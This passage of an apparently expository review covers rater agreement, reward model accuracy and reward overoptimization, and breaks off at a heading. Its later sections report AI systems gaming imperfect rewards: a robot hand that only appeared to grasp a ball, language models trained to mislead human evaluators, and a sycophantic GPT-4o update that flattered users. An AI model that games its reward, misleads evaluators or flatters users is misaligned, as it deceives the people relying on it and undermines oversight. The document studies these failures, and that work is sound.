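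These are small models from 2024, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current judges. But it shows, as WritingPreferenceBench did for reward models, that reliable labels don't guarantee that a model will predict them accurately if it hasn't learned from them.

### From judges to trained reward models

A language model used as a judge relies on its instructions and earlier training, so errors in the human labels affect only the test of its accuracy. A reward model is also trained on such labels, so errors can make the model itself worse. If labels are scarce, agreement between raters should therefore predict a reward model's accuracy more strongly than a judge's. Training can also weaken the link between agreement and accuracy, because a reward model can learn unwritten habits that raters share.

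*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares prompting with training. At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers trained a model to write grading criteria for each question, which a second model then used to score the reports. With criteria from an untrained Qwen3-30B model, the experts' choice scored higher on 58.5% of test pairs. Training on the preferences raised this to 65.7%, compared with 60.8% for criteria from GPT-5. The test labels were the same throughout, so differences in agreement can't explain the seven-point gain from training.

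Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound and attribute most of the remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. But their test labels are majority votes. If three experts voted independently on each pair, a perfect model would match between 71% and 92% of those labels, so the trained model may still have substantial room to improve.

A trained model fell short of the best possible score by a similar margin in *ForeSci* (2026), a test of how well AI agents judge the future direction of AI research. Three people rated how persuasive 1,200 answers were, and the rank correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.818. On tasks it hadn't trained on, a model trained on their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.726 with their average rating. If rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones, a perfect model would have reached about 0.96.

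### Correlation created by the labels

Noisy test labels lower agreement and measured accuracy at the same time. Suppose a model picks the better output in a fraction a of pairs, and each rater independently gives the wrong label with probability η. The model matches a rater when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

The table applies this to a model that is right 90% of the time in three domains where raters make different numbers of mistakes.

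| Raters' error rate | Agreement between two raters | Measured accuracy, one label | Measured accuracy, majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 86% | 90% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 78% | 90% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 70% | 86% |

When each pair has only one label, agreement seems to predict accuracy perfectly, even though the model is equally good in all three domains. Using the majority label from nine raters removes most of the effect. The 0.48 correlation in Richie, Grover and Tsui's simulation arose similarly, from chance variation in shared test labels.

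*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about language-model judges, whose accuracy against imperfect labels measures agreement with the rater rather than correctness. If the raters' error rate η is known, solving the formula for a gives the true accuracy, (measured accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η). The corrected figure will be too high if the model shares the raters' biases.

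For graded scores, unreliable ratings can severely limit the correlation a judge can reach. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language-model judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The averages had an estimated reliability of only 0.093, so even a perfect judge would have a correlation of about 0.30 with them. Grouping the ratings into broader families raised the reliability to 0.731 and the limit to about 0.85, so a judge's correlation with the workers could nearly triple even if the judge did not improve.

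The labels can't explain everything, however, because some texts are evidently hard for both people and models. Nakamura and colleagues also measured how often their 13 models disagreed with each other, which doesn't depend on treating human labels as correct. Two randomly chosen models would disagree on 8% to 9% of the texts where the three people were unanimous, and on 26% to 27% of the texts where the people were split.

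Even so, the models matched the majority view on the split texts about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models can also agree with each other more than people do on questions of interpretation. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and language models sorted written reasons for literary judgements by the criteria the reasons mentioned. For novelty, kappa was 0.27 between people and 0.47 between models.

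### Other differences between domains

Domains also differ in ways that affect accuracy regardless of how much people agree:

- **Closeness of the pairs.** A domain looks easy if its pairs combine strong and weak systems' work, and hard if both outputs come from the same strong system.
- **Filtering.** Removing contested pairs raises measured accuracy as well as agreement, by different amounts in different domains.
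- **Amount of data.** In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected 18,638 general pairs but only 4,918 in science and mathematics. They also drew the general and science prompts from one source and the code and multilingual prompts from another.
- **Prior knowledge.** A language model that has read a great deal of code starts with an advantage in judging it, whatever the raters think.

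*DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models picked the human favorite in the same comparisons, excluding ties. Comparing the two rates gives some idea of how much accuracy depends on the reward model.

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
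| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Mathematics was the easiest domain for both models. Coding was the public model's worst domain, but the proprietary model did slightly better on coding than on the miscellaneous pairs. Some of these differences are within sampling error, but the two models were about 17 points apart on coding and only six apart on the miscellaneous pairs. Agreement rates can't explain why the gap differed between domains, because they are a property of the labels, which were the same for both models.

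How much these differences matter depends on how the agreement rate will be used. Low agreement is partly a sign of close pairs, but a developer can still use it to forecast accuracy in the next domain if that domain has close pairs too. Deciding whether to pay for better raters requires knowing whether disagreement itself lowers accuracy, and a correlation across domains doesn't establish that.

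### A fair test

In a fair test, researchers would train the same base model separately in each domain, with the same number of labels and the same training procedure. They would take the pairs from the same AI systems in every domain and keep all of them, including those the raters disagreed on. They would measure agreement on one set of pairs and accuracy on another, so that the same chance errors couldn't affect both.

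Keeping rater noise out of the accuracy figure would require judging each test pair by a large panel of raters or by an outside result, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a patient follows the advice and recovers. Outside results also expose biases that all raters share. But they measure something other than preference, so a reward model could predict raters' preferences perfectly and still predict these results badly.

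Prior knowledge is the hardest difference between domains to remove, because nobody can train a base model equally on poetry and Python. Researchers could measure the model's accuracy before preference training and then measure how much the preference labels improve it. They could also vary agreement within a domain by using less careful raters or by changing the instructions, as Nakamura and colleagues did for one question.

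Testing whether agreement predicts accuracy would require many domains. With six, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.95. With 20, the range narrows to about 0.2 to 0.8.

None of the studies described so far meets all of these conditions. Nakamura and colleagues used random samples of equal size and the same models for every question, but they trained no model and had only three coders. Lv and colleagues trained a model on preferences in several topics, with kappas from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law, but they report accuracy only for all topics together. They also kept only the two best reports for each question, which makes the pairs harder than those in an unfiltered sample.

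Cost is probably not the main obstacle for a large developer. Having 15 raters judge each of 400 test pairs in 20 domains would take 120,000 judgements, about the minimum that Wang and colleagues needed for three labels on each of their 40,476 pairs. The training labels would be additional.

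## Generalization to new raters and new data

An agreement rate describes how often particular raters agreed about particular outputs. It can change with different raters or prompts, or with outputs that are closer in quality. A reward model trained on the original labels can also fail in a new setting where raters agree just as often as before.

Agreement within each of two groups of raters doesn't show how well a reward model that predicts one group's labels will predict the other's. Suppose that, on every pair of responses, each group has a 95% majority for one response, but the two majorities favor the same response on only 80% of pairs. Two raters from the same group then agree 90.5% of the time. A reward model that always picks the first group's majority choice matches 95% of that group's labels but only 77% of the second group's. Detecting this drop requires comparing labels across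 the groups.

### New raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) tested InstructGPT's reward models on new raters. The researchers split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted the choices of the left-out raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on.

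The drop is small, but the new raters differed little from the original ones. The contractors had all passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. People recruited or instructed differently might be much harder to predict.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with experts using MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On 2,885 of these pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. Even on those 2,885, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a third label, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

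Chance could produce most of this apparent conflict between experts and crowdworkers. If all four raters came from a single population in which, on every pair, two-thirds prefer one response, a sixth prefer the other and a sixth see a tie, any two of them would agree half the time, as Jha's experts did. When the first two raters agreed with each other and the last two did too, their two shared labels would still differ about 20% of the time and favor opposite responses about 10% of the time. Comparing two experts with two other experts would show how much of the difference is due to expertise. Without that comparison, Jha's figures mainly show that two matching labels only weakly predict what the next two raters will choose.

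Three language models used as judges matched the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than the experts' majority. The two groups may have different tastes, with the judges sharing the crowdworkers', or the experts' labels may just have been noisier. The crowdworkers and experts ranked the six AI systems that wrote the responses in the same order.

### Other countries and languages

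Much preference data comes from a few countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the United States and the United Kingdom make up over 40% of the participants in PRISM, although PRISM covers 75 countries. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from, using their answers to a survey about values. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The classifier could add up small differences across many answers, so people in these countries may still agree about most chatbot responses.

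*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between countries more directly. The paper first measured how well a reward model trained on general preference data predicted PRISM participants' choices in seven countries, excluding the United States and the United Kingdom. Accuracy ranged from 51.6% in Mexico to 64.1% in South Africa and averaged 58.6%. The paper then trained a copy of the model on each country's labels and tested each copy on other participants from the same country. Average accuracy rose to 62.1%. Mexico gained the most, reaching 60.9%, while South Africa fell to 61.8%.

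The whole gain can't be attributed to nationality, because PRISM's conversations also differed from the model's original training data. Training on PRISM labels from other countries would show how much of the improvement came from the new conversations. It is also unclear how close 62.1% is to the ceiling. Each PRISM participant judged responses in their own conversations, so there is no agreement rate to compare that figure with.

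Testing a reward model in a new language doesn't necessarily test it on new preferences. *CroCo* (2026) uses a benchmark of English prompts and responses translated into 23 other languages. This shows whether a reward model can still identify the response labeled better in the original benchmark, but speakers of those languages might prefer the other response.

### New batches of conversations

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs from the collection it was trained on. As *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out, this shows whether the model learned the preferences in that collection. Developers need other data to test whether those preferences remain useful with new prompts or response styles.

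Nie and colleagues did this during the development of Meta's chat characters. They trained four reward models, each on all the preference data collected up to a given date, and tested every model on four batches from September to December 2024. In the static data, raters judged replies in existing conversations. In the interactive data, they chatted with a character and judged its replies as they went. Each cell below gives static accuracy first and interactive accuracy second.

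| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

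On batches collected after their training data, the models scored 55% to 62% on static conversations and 50% to 55% on interactive ones. After training on the December batch, a model scored 74.2% on that batch's static conversations and 66.9% on its interactive ones.

Disagreement among raters can't explain the low scores on new batches, because the labels were the same before and after retraining. If raters had been choosing at random in December, training could not have raised accuracy on new pairs to 74.2%. This assumes that the test pairs were separate from the training pairs, since a model could otherwise do well by memorizing them.

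The team had also kept its guidelines almost constant, so changed instructions are an unlikely cause. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences. In support of this, newer data barely helped with older batches. Three more rounds raised accuracy on the September static batch only from 72.5% to 74.2%.

Another possibility is that the reward models learned to recognize the style of whichever version of the chat model raters favored at the time, a clue that would stop working when new versions arrived. The team filtered pairs by differences in length and emoji count, but differences in phrasing could remain. Reward models do respond to a text's source, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that they slightly favor responses from the language model they were built on.

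### The shrinking quality gap

As a system improves, two of its responses to the same prompt tend to become closer in quality, which makes them harder for both raters and reward models to compare. The table shows this effect under the Bradley–Terry model. The last column assumes a reward model whose estimate of the score gap has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1.

| True score gap | Raters who prefer the better response | Agreement between two raters | Reward model picks the better response |
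|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 69% |

The reward model's errors are the same size in every row, but they matter more as the gap shrinks. In practice, the errors may also grow because the improved system produces responses unlike those in the training data.

Meta saw the gap between paired responses shrink while developing the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and generated the responses with better versions of the model as they became available. Raters marked a dramatically larger share of pairs as "negligibly better or unsure" over time and expressed strong preferences less often. These are the raters' own judgments of each gap and don't measure how often two raters agreed. Later batches also contained more conversations with several turns. But the trend fits the low agreement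 that Stiennon and colleagues found on summaries from their system trained on human feedback.

*Compare without Despair* (2024) measured how easily the outputs of two systems could be told apart on each input. Most sets of ratings were inconsistent where this measure was 0.2 or less, but fewer than half were inconsistent at about 0.4. Some of the inconsistency may come from the outputs, since raters saw several different pairs from the same two systems and the better system doesn't always produce the better output.

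The pairs used to measure agreement may have larger margins than the pairs a reward model later scores. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons in large preference datasets had small margins, while curated benchmarks tended to produce larger ones. Agreement on a benchmark could therefore overstate agreement on everyday prompts.

Reward models also appear to do worse on close pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, and 25 ratings for each of 750 single responses. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less with human ratings when the responses were similar in quality or divided the raters. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because when responses have nearly the same average rating, most of the remaining variation is noise.

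Using different models to write the two responses may not widen the gap much. In the same study, the average similarity between different models' responses to a prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river.

Jha's data don't fit the pattern. Experts and crowdworkers gave different majority labels on 48.1% of pairs from closely matched systems and 51.4% of pairs from systems far apart in quality. This may be because a system that is better on average doesn't write a much better response to every prompt. Jha's rule for breaking ties also affects these figures, since the two experts disagreed on about half of all pairs.

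### Surface features that accompany quality

A reward model can match labels that raters agree on just by favoring length, if the better answers in its training data are usually longer. It will then fail on pairs where the longer answer is worse.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model judges content or relies on length and formatting. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, it presents each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, and the incorrect one does in the Hard comparisons. A model that judges content should do well on both, while one that relies on style will do much worse on Hard.

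Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to test reward models trained on different parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. All of them started from the same language model.

| Training data | Weighted kappa | Extra length of preferred responses | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Science and mathematics | 0.894 | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 0.897 | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
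| Multilingual | 0.857 | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |

Agreement was almost the same for the first three datasets, but accuracy on RM-Bench Hard differed by up to 18 points. The multilingual data had the lowest kappa, and the model trained on it scored highest on Hard, even though the benchmark is in English. Filtering had inflated all four kappas, so they may not reflect real differences in agreement.

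How much longer the preferred responses are is a better guide here, especially for code. The raters may have had good reason to favor longer code answers, because their instructions asked them to consider comments and style. But a model that learns to prefer longer answers from these choices will misjudge a short, correct solution. Length doesn't explain everything, because the science data had a slightly larger length difference than the general data and still did better on Hard.

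Length alone reduced the accuracy of a model trained on all the English data more than that of the multilingual model. When both responses were short, the English model chose the correct one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the incorrect response was the longer version, their accuracy fell to 59.8% and 78.3%, respectively. But the English model did better on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can identify correct answers to difficult questions, scoring 73.7% to the multilingual model's 69.4%.

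Other reward models have the same weakness. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five and found an average accuracy of 52.5% on Hard, barely above chance. They then changed only each model's final layer, to make its scores depend less on features such as length and a confident tone, and accuracy rose to 60.8%. They designed the changes to allow only a limited drop in accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs, so a standard test might show little difference between the original and edited models. Part of the gain on Hard comes from the test's design, because the longer response is always wrong and any weakening of a preference for length therefore helps.

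The same five models averaged only 32.8% on real chatbot comparisons in which people had chosen the shorter, plainer response. This result is harder to interpret because even a model without any bias could score below 50% on pairs selected this way. If 60% of people would prefer the longer response in a pair, an ideal model picks it, but the test includes the pair only when the voter came from the other 40%.

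Newer benchmarks can also contain surface clues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for them in RewardBench 2. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest clues in the rejected responses were features such as length and formatting. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate clues was significant. A model could therefore earn part of its score on some subsets without judging quality.

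A surface feature may also predict preferences only within a certain range. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, people tended to favor the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A reward model trained only on moderate differences could learn that longer is always better.

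## Exploitation of the reward model under optimization

A reward model that picks the better of two outputs 90% of the time can still train a system to produce bad outputs. Accuracy is an average over the outputs in a test set, but training favors whatever gets the highest score, including outputs so rare that the test set contains hardly any of them. High agreement between raters reduces this risk if the reward model's mistakes come from noisy labels, but not if they come from a bias that the raters share.

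### How selection finds overrated outputs

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n outputs for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and both methods favor both kinds of output.

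Suppose that the quality of a system's outputs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's score is quality plus an independent error with the same spread. The best-scoring of 100 outputs will then score about 3.5 above average, but only half of that lead comes from quality. The output is really about 1.8 better than average, while a perfect reward model would have found one about 2.5 better. In general, the share of the lead that comes from quality is

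variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this fairly mild form, the score overstates the output's quality, but quality still rises as the score rises.

Quality falls only if the outputs with the very highest scores are worse than the ones they replace. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system produces output A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, with qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% of its weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. The rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst output has the highest reward.

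An ordinary test would barely reveal the problem. If a tester draws pairs of different outputs from this system, the reward model picks the better one about 92% of the time, because C rarely comes up. The table shows the results of using the same reward model for best-of-n sampling.

| Outputs generated (n) | Chance that C is chosen | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
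| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

As the number of outputs to select from increases, the reward of the selected output keeps rising, but its average quality rises and then falls. Selecting from four outputs improves average quality, mostly by replacing B with A. With 19 outputs, that improvement is gone. With 100, there is usually at least one copy of C, which gets selected, and average quality is far below that of an output picked at random.

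### Overoptimization curves

Measuring this effect with people would take many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

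They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the optimized system's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting system. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the starting system follows these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

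α mostly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink as optimization continues. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The reinforcement-learning formula fails very close to the starting point because its slope goes to infinity there.

The developer should stop optimizing when the gold score peaks, which is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, reaching the peak at d = 2 takes about 150 outputs per prompt, while losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. KL divergence grows much faster under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling, so the same value of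 d doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. If so, a lower held-out loss predicts less exploitation, at least when the test labels are correct.

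In the experiment, the gold model always labeled the response it scored higher as the better one, without random error. Human raters who behaved this way would agree on every comparison and always be right. Optimization still exploited the reward models trained on the gold model's labels, so perfect agreement doesn't prevent exploitation, even when raters have no bias. This is because a reward model of limited size, trained on limited data, makes its own mistakes on unfamiliar outputs.

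Human judges have seen the same rise and fall. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a system trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, had improved in human evaluation after 79 steps but was much worse by 158, although its reward kept rising. Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A curve quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the decline.

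### Random errors in the labels

Random label errors should make exploitation worse, since they leave the reward model with less usable information. In the bell-curve example, doubling the variance of the reward model's error reduces the true gain of best-of-100 sampling from 1.8 to 1.4. Experiments are needed to determine whether label errors also make quality start to fall earlier in optimization.

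In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with and without errors in 25% of the labels. They chose 25% to imitate human raters, who typically agree on 60% to 75% of comparisons. That error rate implies about 63% agreement, which is near the low end of the range.

They trained five reward models on the same labels, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against each reward model alone, and against the five together in three ways:

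- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance between the five scores

In best-of-n sampling with clean labels, all three ways of combining the ensemble's scores prevented overoptimization. With noisy labels, averaging no longer prevented it, but the other two still did. This is the study's clearest sign that label noise makes exploitation easier. When labels were noisy, the final gold score was up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model, compared with about 30% when they were clean. This comparison is rough because the percentages depend on the zero point of the reward score, which is arbitrary.

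The spread between the five models' scores helps explain the difference. It started much higher with noisy labels, and it grew about 2.5 times while reinforcement learning optimized the average, apparently because the system was moving towards outputs that some of the models scored too highly. With the variance penalty, the spread grew by only about 20%. Under reinforcement learning, the conservative combinations also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to stop overoptimization completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

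*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared a reward model trained on clean labels with one trained after flipping 30% of them at random. The system optimized against the clean model kept improving, while the gold score of the system optimized against the noisy model began to fall late in training. The first system won 74.3% of its comparisons and the second won 48.7%. The second had also moved further from its starting point, so some of the gap may be due to more optimization rather than a worse reward model, and stopping earlier might have narrowed it.

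*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) suggests that a standard test can miss the damage done by noisy preferences. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean ones on behavior like that in the training data, but further from it on the behavior that reinforcement learning then produced.

The largest recent test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), is more reassuring. They studied how much optimization a given number of labels can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each reward model, they tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

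They first proved a limit for a simplified setting in which the true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once the KL divergence reaches about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt, further optimization can't bring any gain and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about ten times as many outputs in best-of-n sampling.

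As the theory predicted, the peak gold score grew in line with √log M, which explained 99% of the variation between smaller reward models trained on different amounts of clean data. The researchers then drew labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that errors were common on close pairs and rare on clear ones. This changed 33.6% of the labels, which implies that two raters with this much noise would agree on 55% to 66% of pairs. The same curve still explained about 95% of the variation.

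A good fit shows that the peak grows at the same kind of rate with noisy labels, but not that it is as high, because Aouad and colleagues fitted each curve's height and slope separately. Still, the slow growth suggests that random errors do less harm than one might fear. Labels with a 25% flip rate are worth about a quarter as many clean ones. If the peak is simply proportional to √log M, cutting 300,000 labels to 75,000 lowers it by about 6%.

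Low agreement caused by random error is therefore a real but modest warning about exploitation. It predicts a lower peak and probably an earlier decline, and a developer can respond with more labels, an ensemble or less optimization. All of these experiments assume that errors don't favor any particular kind of output. The gold model defines what is good, so they can't show what happens when the labels are consistently wrong in one direction. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

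### A bias that every rater shares

Suppose raters judge an answer by its quality plus half its flattery, without noticing that flattery affects them. Output 1 has a quality of 2 and no flattery, while Output 2 has a quality of 1 and a flattery of 3. In each of the last two rows, quality falls by another point and flattery rises by another three.

| | Quality | Flattery | Raters' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
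| Output 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Output 4 | −1 | 9 | 3.5 |

Every rater prefers output 2 to output 1, so the agreement rate is 100% and kappa is 1. A reward model can learn the rule exactly and match every held-out label. If a system can produce only outputs 1 and 2, training will teach it to produce output 2. If it can keep repeating the change from output 1 to output 2, training will push it towards output 4 and beyond, because each step raises the reward by half a point, even though it lowers quality by a point.

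None of the remedies for random error corrects the raters' shared preference for flattery. More labels from the same raters would only make the inflated estimate of flattery's value more precise. Five reward models trained on these labels would all overrate flattery by the same amount, so neither the lowest score nor the spread between scores would reveal the error. A penalty for outputs predicted to divide raters would also miss flattery, since it doesn't divide them.

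Disagreement would make this reward model safer. If half of the raters were immune to flattery, they would choose output 1 while the others chose output 2. Agreement would fall from 100% to 50%, and the best-fitting reward gap would be zero, so a policy would gain no reward by producing output 2 instead of output 1.

Optimization can amplify even a small shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases that come from the conditions in which people label, and gives the example of a shift from 50% to 53% in the chance of preferring one response. This shift raises agreement between two raters on that pair only from 50% to 50.2%. But a reward model that learns it scores the preferred response slightly higher, and a best-of-n sampler that chooses between the two will pick that response every time.

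Researchers can also build a known bias into a reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge scores each output and a second detects a chosen feature, which earns a fixed bonus. The researchers know exactly which part of the reward doesn't reflect quality, which is nearly impossible to establish with human labels.

### Outputs that only look right

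In an early example, from the same project as the simulated backflip, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to try to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Better-trained raters or larger panels wouldn't have solved the problem.

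In a more familiar case, optimization can push answers well beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues saw systems trained in the InstructGPT setting give very long answers when short ones would have been better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length changed the results but didn't reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

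Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the problem with reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks whose answers they could check. Training on an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers then repeated the training, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed all their tests.

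Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Approval therefore didn't match correctness under either reward, as one led to convincing wrong answers and the other to unconvincing right ones. Persuasive wrong answers may also increase agreement, since they leave raters with fewer doubts to disagree about.

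### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is the closest real counterpart to the flattery example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some forms of it grow stronger during training on human preferences, possibly because raters like answers that affirm their views. The paper also notes that earlier studies often couldn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

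In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

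The tests before release didn't stop it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

This wasn't a clean experiment on rater agreement, because thumbs-up ratings aren't preference pairs, several changes happened at once, and OpenAI didn't report how often users agreed. But the user trial failed in the way the flattery example predicts. Both the trial and the new reward relied on users' approval. If approval leans towards flattery, asking more users gives the same wrong answer with more confidence. The doubts of the few experts who had them would have looked like noise in an agreement rate.

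### Two reward models that disagreed

Meta had a similar problem with the twelfth version of its chat characters, but it also had a second measurement that could have revealed it. Nie and colleagues measured progress partly by how often a reward model rated the new version's replies better than the old version's. On conversations from ordinary users, version 12 won 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually won 50% to 65%. When Meta released it to a random group of users, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people engage at all, barely changed (+0.05%).

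On conversations from internal testers, the reward-model win rate was 43.7%, so version 12's reward-model scores had apparently improved on one kind of conversation and worsened on another. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the system into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep both below 65%, ideally at 60%. The next three versions followed these limits, and engagement rose again.

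A ceiling on the win rate is a practical form of early stopping, but the 65% threshold comes from one failure among eight public releases. It is also unclear what version 12 exploited. Its replies contained many more emojis than usual, and the team changed the guidelines and data to reduce them. But version 11 also used many emojis, and it increased engagement depth by 18.2%. Emojis may have been harmless until there were too many, or something else may have driven users away.

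Inter-rater agreement couldn't have revealed this problem, because it describes the labels, and the same labels can be adequate for light optimization but not for heavy optimization. The useful signals came from comparing two sets of conversations and from observing users' behavior.

### Errors that a rubric doesn't check

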